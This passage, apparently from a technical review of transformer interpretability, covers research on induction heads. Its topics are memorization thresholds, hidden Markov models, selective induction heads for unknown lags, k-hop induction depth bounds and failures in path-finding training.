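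All the models began by predicting from overall symbol frequencies. When K, the number of training chains, was below about 94, they then memorized the tables and failed on new chains. Above about 94, they abruptly formed a statistical induction head, which averages over all earlier matches, and predicted new chains as well as the context allowed. With up to roughly 7,000 chains, the models eventually switched to memorizing and lost this ability if training continued long enough, but with more than that they kept it.

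Memorizing helps on familiar chains because it needs less context. A table for ten symbols has 90 free probabilities, and estimating them all takes a much longer sequence than recognizing which of a few hundred known tables produced the sequence.

The circuit that does this still contains a previous-token head, so each position holds a pair of neighbouring symbols. In the second layer, attention spreads over the whole sequence instead of focusing on matches. It averages the pairs into one vector that identifies the chain, and the last feed-forward network combines this vector with the current symbol to produce the stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by inserting the vector from one chain's sequence into a sequence from another chain. The model then predicted using the first chain's stored probabilities.

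The lower threshold depends on whether the induction head or memorization improves predictions first. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer when there are more of them. Whichever circuit improves predictions first gets more of the training signal and suppresses the other. When the researchers slowed the learning of the previous-token attention that the induction head needs, the threshold about doubled. When they sped up memorizing by telling the model which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. Neither change altered the training chains, so the number of chains alone doesn't determine the outcome.

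The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity, so larger models should have a higher one. In a stripped-down version of the memorizing circuit, the threshold rose steeply with the size of the vector that identifies the chain, and fell tenfold when the last feed-forward network had one fewer layer. The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the 94 because it comes from extrapolating how long models take to start memorizing. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains they had memorized, gives about 5,000.

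If a model fails on a new chain after this kind of training, it has no working induction head, so the failure can't be attributed to one. Success on a new chain is less reliable evidence that a model has an induction head, because in the stripped-down model, a vector with about 100 dimensions or more could store a whole table of transition probabilities. The same circuit could then predict new chains without an induction head.

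### When the symbols never reveal the state

In a hidden Markov model, the states form a Markov chain of order 1, but an observer sees only symbols that each state emits with certain probabilities. The same symbol may come from several states. The best predictor keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it after every symbol:

new belief in state s′ ∝ P(symbol | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s) · old belief in s, with the sum over all states s.

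It then calculates the next symbol's probabilities from the belief. In general, no fixed number of recent symbols contains everything needed to update the belief, so a kth-order induction head can only approximate the update. The approximation is good if the process mixes fast, meaning old states soon stop affecting the present, but worse if it mixes slowly, because symbols from far back still matter.

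In *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) trained transformers with one to seven layers on such processes and compared them with a single-layer recurrent network, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They trained each network on five million sequences of 120 symbols from a single process, then tested it on new sequences from that process. The recurrent network learned every task at the full length. The transformers trained more slowly and were never more accurate.

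How far the transformers fell behind depended on the process. Processes with random transition and emission probabilities mix fast, and a few layers were enough for them at any length. In the harder tasks, the hidden state moves along one of several cycles, and each visible symbol determines which cycle the next step follows. A different first symbol would therefore change every later state. On these tasks, each additional layer roughly doubled the length that a transformer could handle. This fits a method in which the first layer combines the effects of two neighbouring symbols, the second combines those of four, and so on. Hu and colleagues prove that for deterministic processes of this kind, log₂ T layers, rounded up, are enough for T symbols, so seven layers are enough for 120 symbols.

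In those cyclic tasks, however, the networks learned from the correct beliefs at every step, which ordinary next-token prediction doesn't provide. One version tested next-token prediction. Its symbols were mostly random, but occasionally a marker appeared and the next symbol revealed the current state. No transformer learned this task even for short sequences, while the recurrent network did. Letting a transformer feed its own output back in at regular intervals improved performance on the other cyclic tasks, but Hu and colleagues don't expect it to help here, because the training data rarely reveal the state.

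Induction heads can't explain this failure. The symbol after an earlier marker shows an earlier state, so copying it would be useless, and a long stretch of random symbols almost never recurs. The task requires a running calculation that matching earlier symbols can't replace. A network that can update a stored state has an advantage here, as it does on the flip-flop task, where an LSTM made no errors.

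Pretrained models did much better in later experiments, though on a different problem. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen and Llama models a single sequence of up to 2,048 symbols from an unfamiliar process, without training them on the task. They tried 234 settings, with 2 to 64 states and symbols. In many of these, the models' accuracy approached that of a predictor given the true probabilities. The models did less well when the process was very random or mixed slowly.

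With eight states and eight symbols, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed every method that had to learn from the same sequence. These included n-gram counts, a small transformer, an LSTM and the standard Baum-Welch algorithm, which estimates the hidden process directly. Bigrams did best among the n-gram methods because longer patterns were too rare to count reliably.

Near-optimal accuracy can be weak evidence that a model tracks a hidden state. Dai and colleagues found that when mixing is fast, a predictor that has the true probabilities but uses only the last symbol does almost as well as one that uses the whole sequence. A basic induction head with enough context could therefore come close to the optimum in these settings. Slow-mixing settings are a better test, and the models were further from the optimum there. Dai and colleagues' benchmark is also flawed because it finds the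 most likely sequence of hidden states, whereas the best prediction of the next symbol takes all possible states into account.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by comparing 12 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the exact optimum. All 75 settings had four hidden states, and the sequences were up to 4,096 symbols long. The models' predicted probabilities, not just their top choices, generally approached the optimum as the context grew, though not in every setting.

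Neither study resolves Hu and colleagues' hardest case. The pretrained models had to infer an unknown process from one sequence, while Hu and colleagues' networks had millions of sequences from a fixed process. The later studies varied randomness, mixing speed and size, but didn't set out to test processes in which every symbol permanently affects the hidden state. The 2026 study also restricted its transition tables in a way that rules out deterministic cycles. The pretrained models' results do refute the worry that transformers are bad at hidden Markov models in general.

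How the models do this is only partly clear. The 2026 study compared their predictions with those of several known algorithms. One adds up separate contributions from the last n symbols. Another gives every combination of the last n symbols its own weight, as the exclusive-or rule requires. A third, the spectral method, estimates how often symbols occur alone, in pairs and in triples, and uses these frequencies to update a belief about the hidden state. Each of these resembled the models in some settings, but none did in all. The researchers could rule out only Baum-Welch, because it did well on short contexts, where the models were still improving gradually.

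Dai and colleagues also trained a single-layer, single-head transformer on one three-state process. It learned to attend to a few recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best predictor that adds up contributions from the last eight symbols. The model needed no induction head because a short window was enough and it could store the process in its weights. Interventions on the residual stream of the pretrained models showed that they use different internal representations, at different layers, for different kinds of process. The researchers examined whole layers rather than individual heads, so nobody yet knows how much of the pretrained models' success on hidden Markov models depends on induction heads.

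## Sequences in which the relevant token lies at an unknown lag

The Markov chains in the last section depended on the same few positions in every sequence, so a model could learn those positions during training. In other data, the distance back to the relevant token varies between sequences, and a model must infer it from the sequence itself. For example, in a table of figures written out row by row, a number may depend on the one above it, which lies one row's width back, and the width varies from table to table. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a simplified version of this problem. A small transformer with three attention layers solves it nearly as well as possible, but the textbook induction head can't solve it.

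### Interleaved Markov chains

Each symbol in the researchers' sequences depends only on the symbol k steps back, where k is the lag. A table gives the probability of each next symbol given that earlier one, and the table is the same for every sequence in training and testing. For each sequence, the researchers draw a lag at random from a short list, such as 1, 2 and 3, and keep it until the end. The model receives only the symbols as input.

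With a lag of 2, the symbols at odd positions form one first-order chain, and those at even positions form another. Both follow the same table, but neither affects the other. A lag of 3 interleaves three such chains.

Matching the current symbol works only if the lag is 1. With any longer lag, the current symbol and the next one belong to different chains, so the current symbol carries no information about the next. An induction head still finds earlier copies of the current symbol, but over a long sequence the symbols that followed those copies just match the overall symbol frequencies.

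A chain with lag k is a special case of a chain of order k, so a kth-order induction head could eventually learn the right probabilities by counting. But the amount of data it needs grows as

(number of symbols)^(k + 1), where k is the largest possible lag.

With five symbols and lags of up to 3, there are 625 combinations of four symbols, and a sequence of 128 symbols contains at most 125 of them. Lags of up to 5 raise the number of combinations to 15,625. Most of these combinations don't need to be counted, because only one of the k preceding symbols matters and the table has just 25 entries.

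### Finding the lag in three layers

D'Angelo and colleagues set by hand the weights of a three-layer transformer that finds the lag. It has no MLPs, and each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which keeps the results of different steps separate. Suppose the possible lags are 1, 2 and 3.

The first layer scores every transition under each lag. At position i, its head attends only to the three preceding positions. The attention score for each one is the logarithm of the probability, according to the table, that the symbol there leads to the symbol at i. The attention formula turns these logarithms back into probabilities and scales them to add up to one. If s(i) is the symbol at position i, the share for lag k is

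p(i, k) = P(s(i) given s(i − k)) / Σ P(s(i) given s(i − m)), with the sum over all possible lags m.

A share close to one means that lag k explains the symbol much better than the other lags do.

The second layer gathers the shares from the whole sequence, but the first layer stores each share under the position it attended to. The lag-2 share from position 10 and the lag-1 share from position 9 are both in the slot for position 8, so a head that averaged positions 9 and 10 would mix the two shares. To avoid this, the construction uses three heads that each collect every third position. At position 10, one head covers positions 10, 7 and 4, another covers 9 and 6, and the last covers 8 and 5.

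The third layer chooses the lag. To predict the symbol after position T, its head can attend to positions T, T − 1 and T − 2, which are the relevant ones for lags of 1, 2 and 3. The share of attention for lag k is

w(k) = exp(β · average of p(i, k)) / Σ exp(β · average of p(i, m)), with the sum over all possible lags m.

The averages exclude the first L positions, where L is the largest lag, because the symbols there are independent random draws. The constant β determines how strongly the head favours the best lag. When β is large, nearly all the attention goes to one position. The head copies the symbol at that position, and the output layer looks up that symbol's row in the table.

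D'Angelo and colleagues call this circuit a selective induction head, although it doesn't search for an earlier occurrence of any symbol. It copies the symbol on which the prediction depends, whereas a textbook induction head copies the symbol it predicts. The circuit is more like a previous-token head with an adjustable distance.

### An example with four symbols

The table below gives the probabilities for a small alphabet. Each letter usually leads to the next one, and d leads back to a.

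| Letter k steps back | Next is a | Next is b | Next is c | Next is d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| d | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a lag of 2, this table could produce the sequence c a a b d c a d. The first three letters are random draws. Each later letter is the likely successor of the letter two places back, except the d at position 5, where the a at position 3 made b more likely. Position 7 is also an a, so the most likely ninth letter is b.

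An induction head would predict c, because c followed the only earlier d, but the true probability of c is 0.1. Using the table with a lag of 1 would give a, and with a lag of 3 would give d. Each cell in the next table shows the transition's probability and then its share.

| Position and letter | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, b | 0.7, share 0.47 | 0.7, share 0.47 | 0.1, share 0.07 |
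| 5, d | 0.1, share 0.33 | 0.1, share 0.33 | 0.1, share 0.33 |
| 6, c | 0.1, share 0.11 | 0.7, share 0.78 | 0.1, share 0.11 |
| 7, a | 0.1, share 0.11 | 0.7, share 0.78 | 0.1, share 0.11 |
| 8, d | 0.1, share 0.11 | 0.7, share 0.78 | 0.1, share 0.11 |
| Average share | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Lag 2 has the highest average share, 0.40 above lag 1. With β at 100, the value in the hand-built models, it outweighs lag 1 by a factor of e^40. The third layer therefore attends to position 7 and copies the a, and the model gives b a probability of 0.7. On such a short sequence, the hand-built model's averages would differ slightly from these because its three heads cover unequal numbers of positions. The unlikely d at position 5 doesn't favor any lag because it is equally unlikely under all of them. Over a long sequence with this table and a lag of 2, the average share would approach 0.51 for lag 2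 and 0.25 for each of the others.

### How the rule differs from Bayesian averaging

The best possible predictor also weighs the lags, but by their posterior probabilities. Since all lags are equally likely at the start,

posterior(k) ∝ product of P(s(i) given s(i − k)) over all positions i after the first L.

In the example, the products are 0.00007 for lag 1, 0.024 for lag 2 and 0.00001 for lag 3, so lag 2 has a posterior probability of 0.997. The predictor then averages the three relevant rows of the table, weighting each by its lag's posterior probability. This method, called Bayesian model averaging, gives b a probability of 0.698.

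If the table gives a transition at some lag a probability of zero, Bayes' rule eliminates that lag permanently. In the attention circuit, the same transition only contributes a share of zero to the lag's average, so the circuit can still select that lag.

The circuit also doesn't become more certain as the sequence gets longer, because it averages the evidence instead of accumulating it as Bayes' rule does. With β at 5 in the example, the weight on the correct lag would level off at about 0.65. A large β solves this but makes the circuit overconfident early on, when a few chance transitions may favour the wrong lag. D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained models learn large values of β, so their predictions are close to those of maximum likelihood, which uses only the lag with the highest product. Maximum likelihood and Bayesian averaging agree once the sequence is long enough.

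### What trained transformers do

To see whether training finds this solution, D'Angelo and colleagues trained three-layer models on sequences of 128 symbols from an alphabet of five. Some had the hand-built model's special architecture, and others were standard transformers with learned position codes. The researchers measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the true ones. Whether the possible lags were 1 to 3 or 1 to 5, both kinds of trained model did as well as the hand-built one, which matched maximum likelihood.

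Attention-only models with two layers couldn't solve the task, whether they had one or three heads in each layer. Adding layers beyond the third didn't help. Three layers may be necessary because scoring, gathering and choosing in the construction each use the result of the step before. But the failure of two-layer models has only been shown experimentally, and it may not hold for those with MLPs, which did better than theory suggested on higher-order chains.

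Two layers should still be enough for a partial solution. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that a two-layer induction circuit can also use partial matches. The circuit compares the last k symbols with every earlier stretch of the same length and multiplies the attention by a fixed factor for each symbol that matches. In the four-letter example, suppose the factor is 20 for each of the last three letters. Over a long sequence, about 87 percent of the attention would go to places where the relevant letter matches, and the model would give b a probability of 0.62, compared with the true 0.7. It would not need to be given the table or the lag. However, the factors are part of the trained weights, so the circuit can't concentrate on lag 2 in one sequence and lag 3 in the next.

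The number of heads in the second layer affects how much of the sequence the model can use. A hand-built model with one head and three possible lags collects only every third position, or about 42 of the 125 scored symbols. It can still find the lag but needs a longer sequence to do so reliably. With five possible lags, trained models improved with each additional head up to five but not beyond that, as expected from the construction. But trained models with a single head did better than the hand-built version, and they combined the scores in a way that the researchers couldn't interpret.

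Lags that aren't adjacent can require extra heads. For lags 1, 3 and 4, collecting every third position would mix a lag-4 score with the lag-1 score from three positions earlier, so the construction collects every fourth position and needs four heads. Trained models also handled this case. For two lags, D'Angelo and colleagues found a design that needs only one head. The two candidate positions hold scores from different parts of the sequence and together use all the evidence. For each position, the third layer adds the scores for that position's own lag and subtracts those for the other lag. On short sequences, trained models in the two-lag task were closer to Bayesian averaging than to maximum likelihood.

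The attention patterns also suggest that trained models use this method. For lags 3, 5 and 7, the first and third layers of the trained models looked almost identical to the hand-built ones, and the first layer had learned the logarithms of the table. The second layer had a similar diagonal pattern but combined the positions differently. This evidence is weaker than that from the earlier tests of induction and anti-induction heads, because the researchers compared attention patterns and accuracy without disabling parts of the circuit.

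### An unproved claim

The circuit finds the correct lag only if that lag has the highest average share in the long run. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the correct lag has the highest average raw probability. But attention computes each share by dividing a lag's probability by the sum over all lags, which could in principle change the order. D'Angelo and colleagues state in their Claim 1 that it never does, so the expected share of the correct lag is always at least as large as that of any other.

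They prove the claim when there are two candidate lags, and when the symbols at all the candidate lags are independent of each other. With candidate lags of 1, 2 and 3, the symbols are independent only if the true lag is 3, because each then belongs to a different chain. If the true lag is 2, the symbols one and three steps back belong to the same chain, so the proof doesn't apply. The four-letter example still satisfies the claim, as its long-run averages of 0.51 and 0.25 show.

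A simulation of the general case used 12 candidate lags between 1 and 28 and 1,000 random tables over ten symbols. For each table and each true lag, it generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 symbols. The true lag had the highest expected share every time. Any exceptions must therefore be rare among random tables, but the simulation can't rule them out for tables with an unusual structure.

### Changing lags and unfamiliar tables

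The circuit's first layer contains the table and attends only to the lags on the training list. Both are fixed after training, so the circuit would fail on a sequence with a new table or a new lag. The largest lag in the experiments with trained models was only 7, so the results provide little evidence about dependence on a distant symbol.

The circuit would also have trouble with a lag that changes partway through a sequence, because it gives old and recent evidence equal weight. If the lag changes after 60 symbols, the new lag would need roughly another 60 to overtake the old one. A follow-up paper, *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), studies sequences in which the lag can change at every step. Each sequence has its own hidden weights, such as 70 percent for lag 1, 20 percent for lag 2 and 10 percent for lag 3, and each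 new symbol uses a lag drawn with those probabilities. Because several lags contribute, the model has to estimate the weights and blend the rows of the table to predict well.

The formula for w(k) is a reasonable way to do this. Mirror descent is a standard method for adjusting a set of weights that must add up to one. Each step multiplies every weight by an exponential factor, which is larger if increasing that weight would improve the fit more, and then rescales the weights so that they still add up to one. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that a single step from equal weights gives exactly the formula for w(k), with β determined by the step size. They also prove that the result is close to the Bayesian estimate when there is little evidence.

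Three-layer transformers trained on this task matched the one-step method. They were close to the Bayesian optimum on short sequences but fell behind on longer ones of up to 1,984 symbols. Five-layer models did about as well as two steps of mirror descent. One head per layer was enough because the model used relative position codes to store each score by its lag instead of its absolute position. The earlier construction therefore needed several heads because of how it stored the scores, not because the task required them. The table of transition probabilities was still the same for all sequences.

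Other studies did not require a known table, but they tested different kinds of structure. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes transformers trained on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains with random tables. Given a new chain, the models inferred its order from the context, then used counts of pairs for order 1 or four-symbol sequences for order 3. The relevant symbols were always the most recent ones, so the models only had to choose how many to use.

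Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested a harder hidden structure. Each of their 16 symbols stands for a pair of values, and the two values follow independent Markov chains. The transition tables and the code that assigns symbols to pairs are new in every sequence. A model that infers the code can learn two small tables instead of one large one. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had an excess loss of 0.13 to 0.14 bits per symbol relative to a predictor given the tables and the code, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of an ideal predictor that does not use the pair structure. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the optimum of 0.038. Transformers can therefore infer unfamiliar tables and structure together, at least in this task, but they seem to need more depth.

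In the same study, Feder and Urbanke took models trained on sources with known codes and unchanging tables, and replaced both tables after 256 symbols. At symbol 1,024, the models still had an extra loss of 0.350 bits, almost the same as the 0.345 predicted for an ideal Bayesian predictor that assumes the tables never change. We should therefore expect any model that has learned to rely on stable rules to recover slowly when they change. The result doesn't show that attention is unable to adapt, and training on sequences whose rules change might produce a different strategy.

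*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to the original one. Symbols depend on random predecessors, and the transformer must infer which ones.

### Selection in a pretrained language model

All these models were trained on artificial sequences, and no study has yet found a circuit in a large language model that chooses among lags in this way. Some of the parts do exist, such as heads in Gemma, Qwen and Llama that attend at various fixed distances. A selective induction head would also need to use the context to score those distances and change its attention accordingly.

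The closest evidence from a pretrained model comes from *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines Qwen2.5-1.5B on sequences built from repeated chunks, where the same token can have different successors depending on the larger chunk around it. Some heads carried information about that chunk, including one that attended to the preceding token. A chain of such heads could pass information forward from more distant tokens, one step at a time, and help induction heads attend to a successor from the right context. This would resolve an ambiguous match, but it still depends on finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, which is usually the wrong token to look for when the lag is unknown.

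## Chains of lookups: multi-hop induction and path finding

Sometimes the token that an induction head retrieves is only the starting point for another lookup. If a story mentions that a letter is in the box and, elsewhere, that the box is in the cellar, finding the letter takes two lookups, and the second can't start until the first has returned "box". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, turned this into a task called k-hop induction. One hop goes from position i to the position just after the latest earlier occurrence of the same token:

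hop(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which the token at j − 1 equals the token at i.

The answer is the token reached after k hops, or a blank if one of the hops finds no match.

Their example is the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a. The last token is an a, and the previous a is at position 6. A b follows it at position 7, so one hop gives b. The previous b is at position 4, and c follows it, so two hops give c. A third hop would give a blank because there is no earlier c.

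A textbook induction head can't produce the c. It would attend to both earlier a's and return a blend of the tokens that follow them, e and b.

### Doubling the jump with each layer

Sanford and colleagues prove that following a chain takes far fewer layers than the obvious method, which uses one layer per hop after an initial layer of previous-token heads. Fewer layers are enough because every position can do its own lookup at the same time.

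In their construction, the first layer records the previous token at each position, and the second finds where one hop leads. After two layers, position 12 in the example holds "one hop leads to 7", and position 7 holds "one hop leads to 5". In the third layer, position 12 attends to position 7 and copies what it finds there, so it now knows that two hops lead to 5. In the fourth layer, each position attends to its two-hop destination and copies the two-hop destination recorded there, which gives four hops. The longest jump after L layers is therefore

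2^(L − 2) hops.

For other values of k, each position also keeps a partial result and adds up jumps of different sizes, such as 4 + 1 for five hops. One head per layer is enough, and the width doesn't have to grow with the sequence length.

The theorem gives the number of layers as ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is correct if k is a power of two, but otherwise the doubling method needs one more layer. For example, after three layers each position holds at most its two-hop destination, so finding the three-hop destination takes a fourth. Rounding up instead gives the right number for every k.

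The task always requires finding the latest occurrence, which no C-RASP program can do at every sequence length. The construction is consistent with that result because it uses different weights for each length and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the length. It shows that a suitable transformer exists for any given length, but not that a model trained on short sequences would succeed on longer ones.

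### How far trained models got

Sanford and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with two to six layers, four heads per layer and a width of 128. Each input had 100 tokens. The first token gave the number of hops, from 0 to 16, and the other 99 were random symbols from an alphabet of four, with no symbol appearing twice in a row. The models had to give the answer at every position.

Each added layer roughly doubled the longest chain a model could follow. Two layers were enough for one hop, three for two hops, four for four, five for eight, and six for 16, the longest chain in the test. The three-layer model had an error below 1 percent on one and two hops, but its error rose rapidly from three hops on, as the rounded-up formula predicts.

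The models were limited by the number of lookups that depend on one another, rather than by the distance to the relevant tokens. With four symbols, a hop goes back three tokens on average, so 16 hops cover only about 48 tokens.

Beyond its limit, a model could still do somewhat better than chance. The four-layer model got 39 percent of the answers right on 16 hops, compared with 25 percent for a random guess among four symbols. Sanford and colleagues suspect that it used statistical regularities, which are easier to use when the alphabet is small and the model's width exceeds the sequence length.

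Doubling both the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, but it needed more parameters. It took the two-layer model from 0.41 to 1.61 million, whereas a third layer took it only to 0.61 million.

The attention patterns suggest that the models learned the doubling method. Under that method, layers two to six would attend to the positions one, one, two, four and eight hops back. When the researchers gave the six-layer model a 16-hop problem, they found heads in those layers that attended one, one, two, three and eight hops back. They didn't disable any heads, which would have given stronger evidence.

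Models don't always learn to double the number of hops with each layer. With only 1,000 training sequences, the six-layer model did far better than the four-layer one on three hops, apparently by taking one hop in each of three successive layers. The four-layer model had only two layers with heads that did this. With 3,000 sequences, the models did nearly as well as with unlimited data.

### What a single layer can't do

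*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves how large a single layer must be to follow one hop, which the textbook circuit does with two layers.

Suppose Alice has a list of bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but only Alice can send a message. Since she doesn't know which bit he wants, her message must be at least as long as the list. They can turn this into an induction problem by placing a marker before each bit. Bob sets the marker before his chosen bit to a question mark and the others to zero, and the sequence ends with another question mark. One hop from the end then leads to the bit he wants.

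In a one-layer transformer, each head computes a weighted average over all tokens. Alice can therefore summarise all her tokens by sending Bob, for each head, their weighted average and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob can combine these with his own tokens to work out the model's answer. If the model is always right, this message must be as long as the list, which gives

heads · width · precision ≥ constant · n

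for a sequence of n tokens. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows with log n. This is the exponential difference mentioned earlier, since n is exponentially larger than log n.

The bound matters mainly for very long sequences. A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has a product of 65,536, so the theorem can't explain why much smaller one-layer models fail to learn induction on texts of a few hundred tokens. A layer that solved the task on its own would have to pack nearly the whole sequence into its output, which is probably hard to learn even when the output is large enough.

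A result from September 2026 holds for any width and any precision. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that k heads in a single attention-only layer can't follow k + 1 hops. The case of one head and two hops shows why. Take two bits, x and y, and write the sequence

a, x, b, (1 − x), ?, s, ?

where s is a if y is 0 and b if y is 1. The first hop from the final question mark leads to s. The second leads to x if s is a, and to 1 − x if s is b. The answer is therefore the exclusive-or of x and y.

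Let F(x, y) be the score for answering 0 minus the score for answering 1, multiplied by the head's total attention weight to remove the division. The weight is positive, so F has the same sign as the difference between the scores. Each token depends on at most one of the two bits, so F is a sum of terms that each depend on x or on y, but never on both. It follows that

F(0, 0) + F(1, 1) = F(0, 1) + F(1, 0).

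A correct model needs both values on the right to be negative and both values on the left to be nonnegative, which is impossible. With k heads, each term can involve up to k bits, and a similar cancellation rules out k + 1 hops.

The proof assumes that no MLP follows the attention layer, because an MLP could combine the bits non-linearly. It also gives only a minimum of k + 1 heads. The true requirement may be much higher, since the known one-layer solutions need exponentially more heads as the number of hops grows.

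### Must depth grow with the number of hops?

Both proofs are about single-layer models. For deeper models, Sanford and colleagues argue that the number of layers must grow with log k, but their proof depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing.

The 1-vs-2 cycle conjecture concerns a group of machines that each store a small part of a graph and exchange messages in rounds. The graph is either one large cycle or two cycles of half the size. The conjecture is that the machines need a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes to tell which it is.

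The proof turns this graph problem into a k-hop problem. The machines can rewrite a graph with k nodes as a token sequence in which every two hops follow one edge. A chain of k hops then follows k/2 edges and returns to the starting node only if the graph consists of two cycles. The machines can also simulate a transformer using a constant number of rounds per layer. A transformer that solved k-hop induction with too few layers would therefore let them distinguish the graphs faster than the conjecture allows.

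The literature on these bounds contains neither a proof of the conjecture nor a known counterexample. Liu, Yu and colleagues still listed it among "widely believed" conjectures in *Fast attention mechanisms* (September 2025). They also cite earlier work showing general obstacles to proving lower bounds of this kind.

Even if the conjecture is true, the bound covers only chains of up to roughly the square root of the sequence length, in models whose number of heads times width stays well below k. The trained models were much wider than that. The experiments support the claim that one more layer can at most double the reachable number of hops, but the bound doesn't prove it because it leaves the constant in front of log k unspecified.

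### Recurrent models and written-out steps

Recurrent networks did better than transformers on the flip-flop task and the hardest hidden Markov models, but chains of lookups favour transformers. Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on the conjecture, that a recurrent network can solve k-hop induction only if

layers ≥ k, or width ≥ constant · N / k⁶,

where N is the sequence length. This includes state-space models such as Mamba.

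The hard sequences have the links of the chain in reverse order. The first hop goes to the last stretch of the sequence, the next hop to the stretch before it, and so on. A recurrent layer reads from left to right, so it passes the entries for the final link long before the earlier hops determine which one matters. It must either store all the entries or leave the next link to another layer. A transformer can look back at any entry once the previous hop has identified it.

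Because of the k⁶ factor, this bound is informative only for long sequences. For ten hops, N / k⁶ reaches 1 only at a million tokens, so the bound is not evidence that Mamba would fail on ten hops in a document of ordinary length.

Similar bounds apply to two faster approximations of attention. One replaces the attention formula with a product of smaller matrices, and the other restricts most attention to a local window. But Liu, Yu and colleagues designed a faster kind of attention that compares each query only with keys similar to it, and proved that it can still follow k hops with nearly the minimum number of layers.

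A model with too few layers can compensate by writing down intermediate results, because each token it writes becomes part of the input and the next lookup can start from it. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens for k hops, unless the product of its heads, width and precision grows in proportion to N / k⁶. They add that a number of tokens proportional to k is enough. The model could, for example, write the position of the match in one step and the token after it in the next. Writing therefore takes about as many steps as there are hops, whereas each extra layer can double the length of the jump. Their proof doesn't cover how many tokens a model with several layers would need to write.

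### A path that training fails to find

The k-hop results show that a moderately deep transformer can follow a long chain and can learn to do so through training, but training can also completely fail to find such a solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a path-finding task in which several arms of equal length lead away from a central node. The model receives all the connections in shuffled order, along with the central node and the end node of one arm, and has to output the path from the centre to that end node.

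Suppose the arms are 5 → 8 → 1 → 4 and 5 → 2 → 9 → 7, and the goal is 4. The model might see the connections in this order:

8 1 | 2 9 | 5 2 | 1 4 | 5 8 | 9 7

It should answer 5 8 1 4. Only the step after 5 involves a choice, since both 8 and 2 follow it. The easiest way to decide is to work backwards from the goal, from 4 to 1 and then from 1 to 8. This is another chain of lookups, which a transformer could follow with the doubling method.

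Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a Mamba model from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 large. They used 200,000 training examples for each graph shape, with node labels drawn from 100 values, and tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. The models fit the training examples perfectly. On new graphs, they found the correct path only as often as they would by picking an arm at random, about 50 percent of the time with two arms, 20 percent with five and 10 percent with ten.

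Bachmann and Nagarajan propose an explanation based on teacher forcing, the standard way to train a language model. At each step of training, the model receives the correct answer up to that point instead of its own output. Once it has received 5 8, it can predict 1 by finding the connection that begins with 8, and then predict 4 the same way, without using the goal. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

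After the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to work backwards only from the first choice. The signal from that one token is weak because a method with any wrong step predicts it no better than a guess. With five steps and ten candidate operations for each, there would be 100,000 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that learning from such a signal takes time exponential in the number of steps.

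Two measurements support their account and show that the models had learned to follow connections but not to choose between them. The models chose the right first node only about one time in d, where d is the number of arms. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, except on some graphs with many arms.

### The part played by induction

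Bachmann and Nagarajan write that an "induction head-like module" could implement the shortcut. This is an interpretation, since their tests examined the models' answers and not their attention heads. Mamba, which has no attention heads, failed in the same way.

The textbook head would also have to attend more to occurrences of the current token at the start of a connection. In the example, 8 appears once before 1 and once before a separator, so a head that matched only the current token would split its attention between the two.

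Like the shortcut, the backward solution uses lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe each step as a head that finds a node in the list and outputs a token from before it, much as an anti-induction head does. The trouble is that a single forward lookup explains most of the training data, while the backward lookups are useful only when several work together.

Path finding differs from most of the earlier experiments, in which the rule "what followed last time will follow again" gave a wrong or uncertain answer. In path finding, a similar operation gives the correct answer at every step but one, and its success may prevent the model from learning what that step requires.

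### When transformers do solve it

Even models trained from scratch could solve the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to output the path in reverse, from the goal back to the centre. Each node has only one predecessor, so every step is a single lookup. The model writes down each intermediate node before it needs the next one, so the reversed answer works like written-out steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same strategy on trees, where a transformer learns to write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

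They also tried hiding the correct answer during training, replacing its tokens in the input with identical placeholders so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This prevented the shortcut, but usually made the task so hard that the models couldn't even fit the training examples. It worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the nodes near the goal first, as we would expect if they were working backwards.

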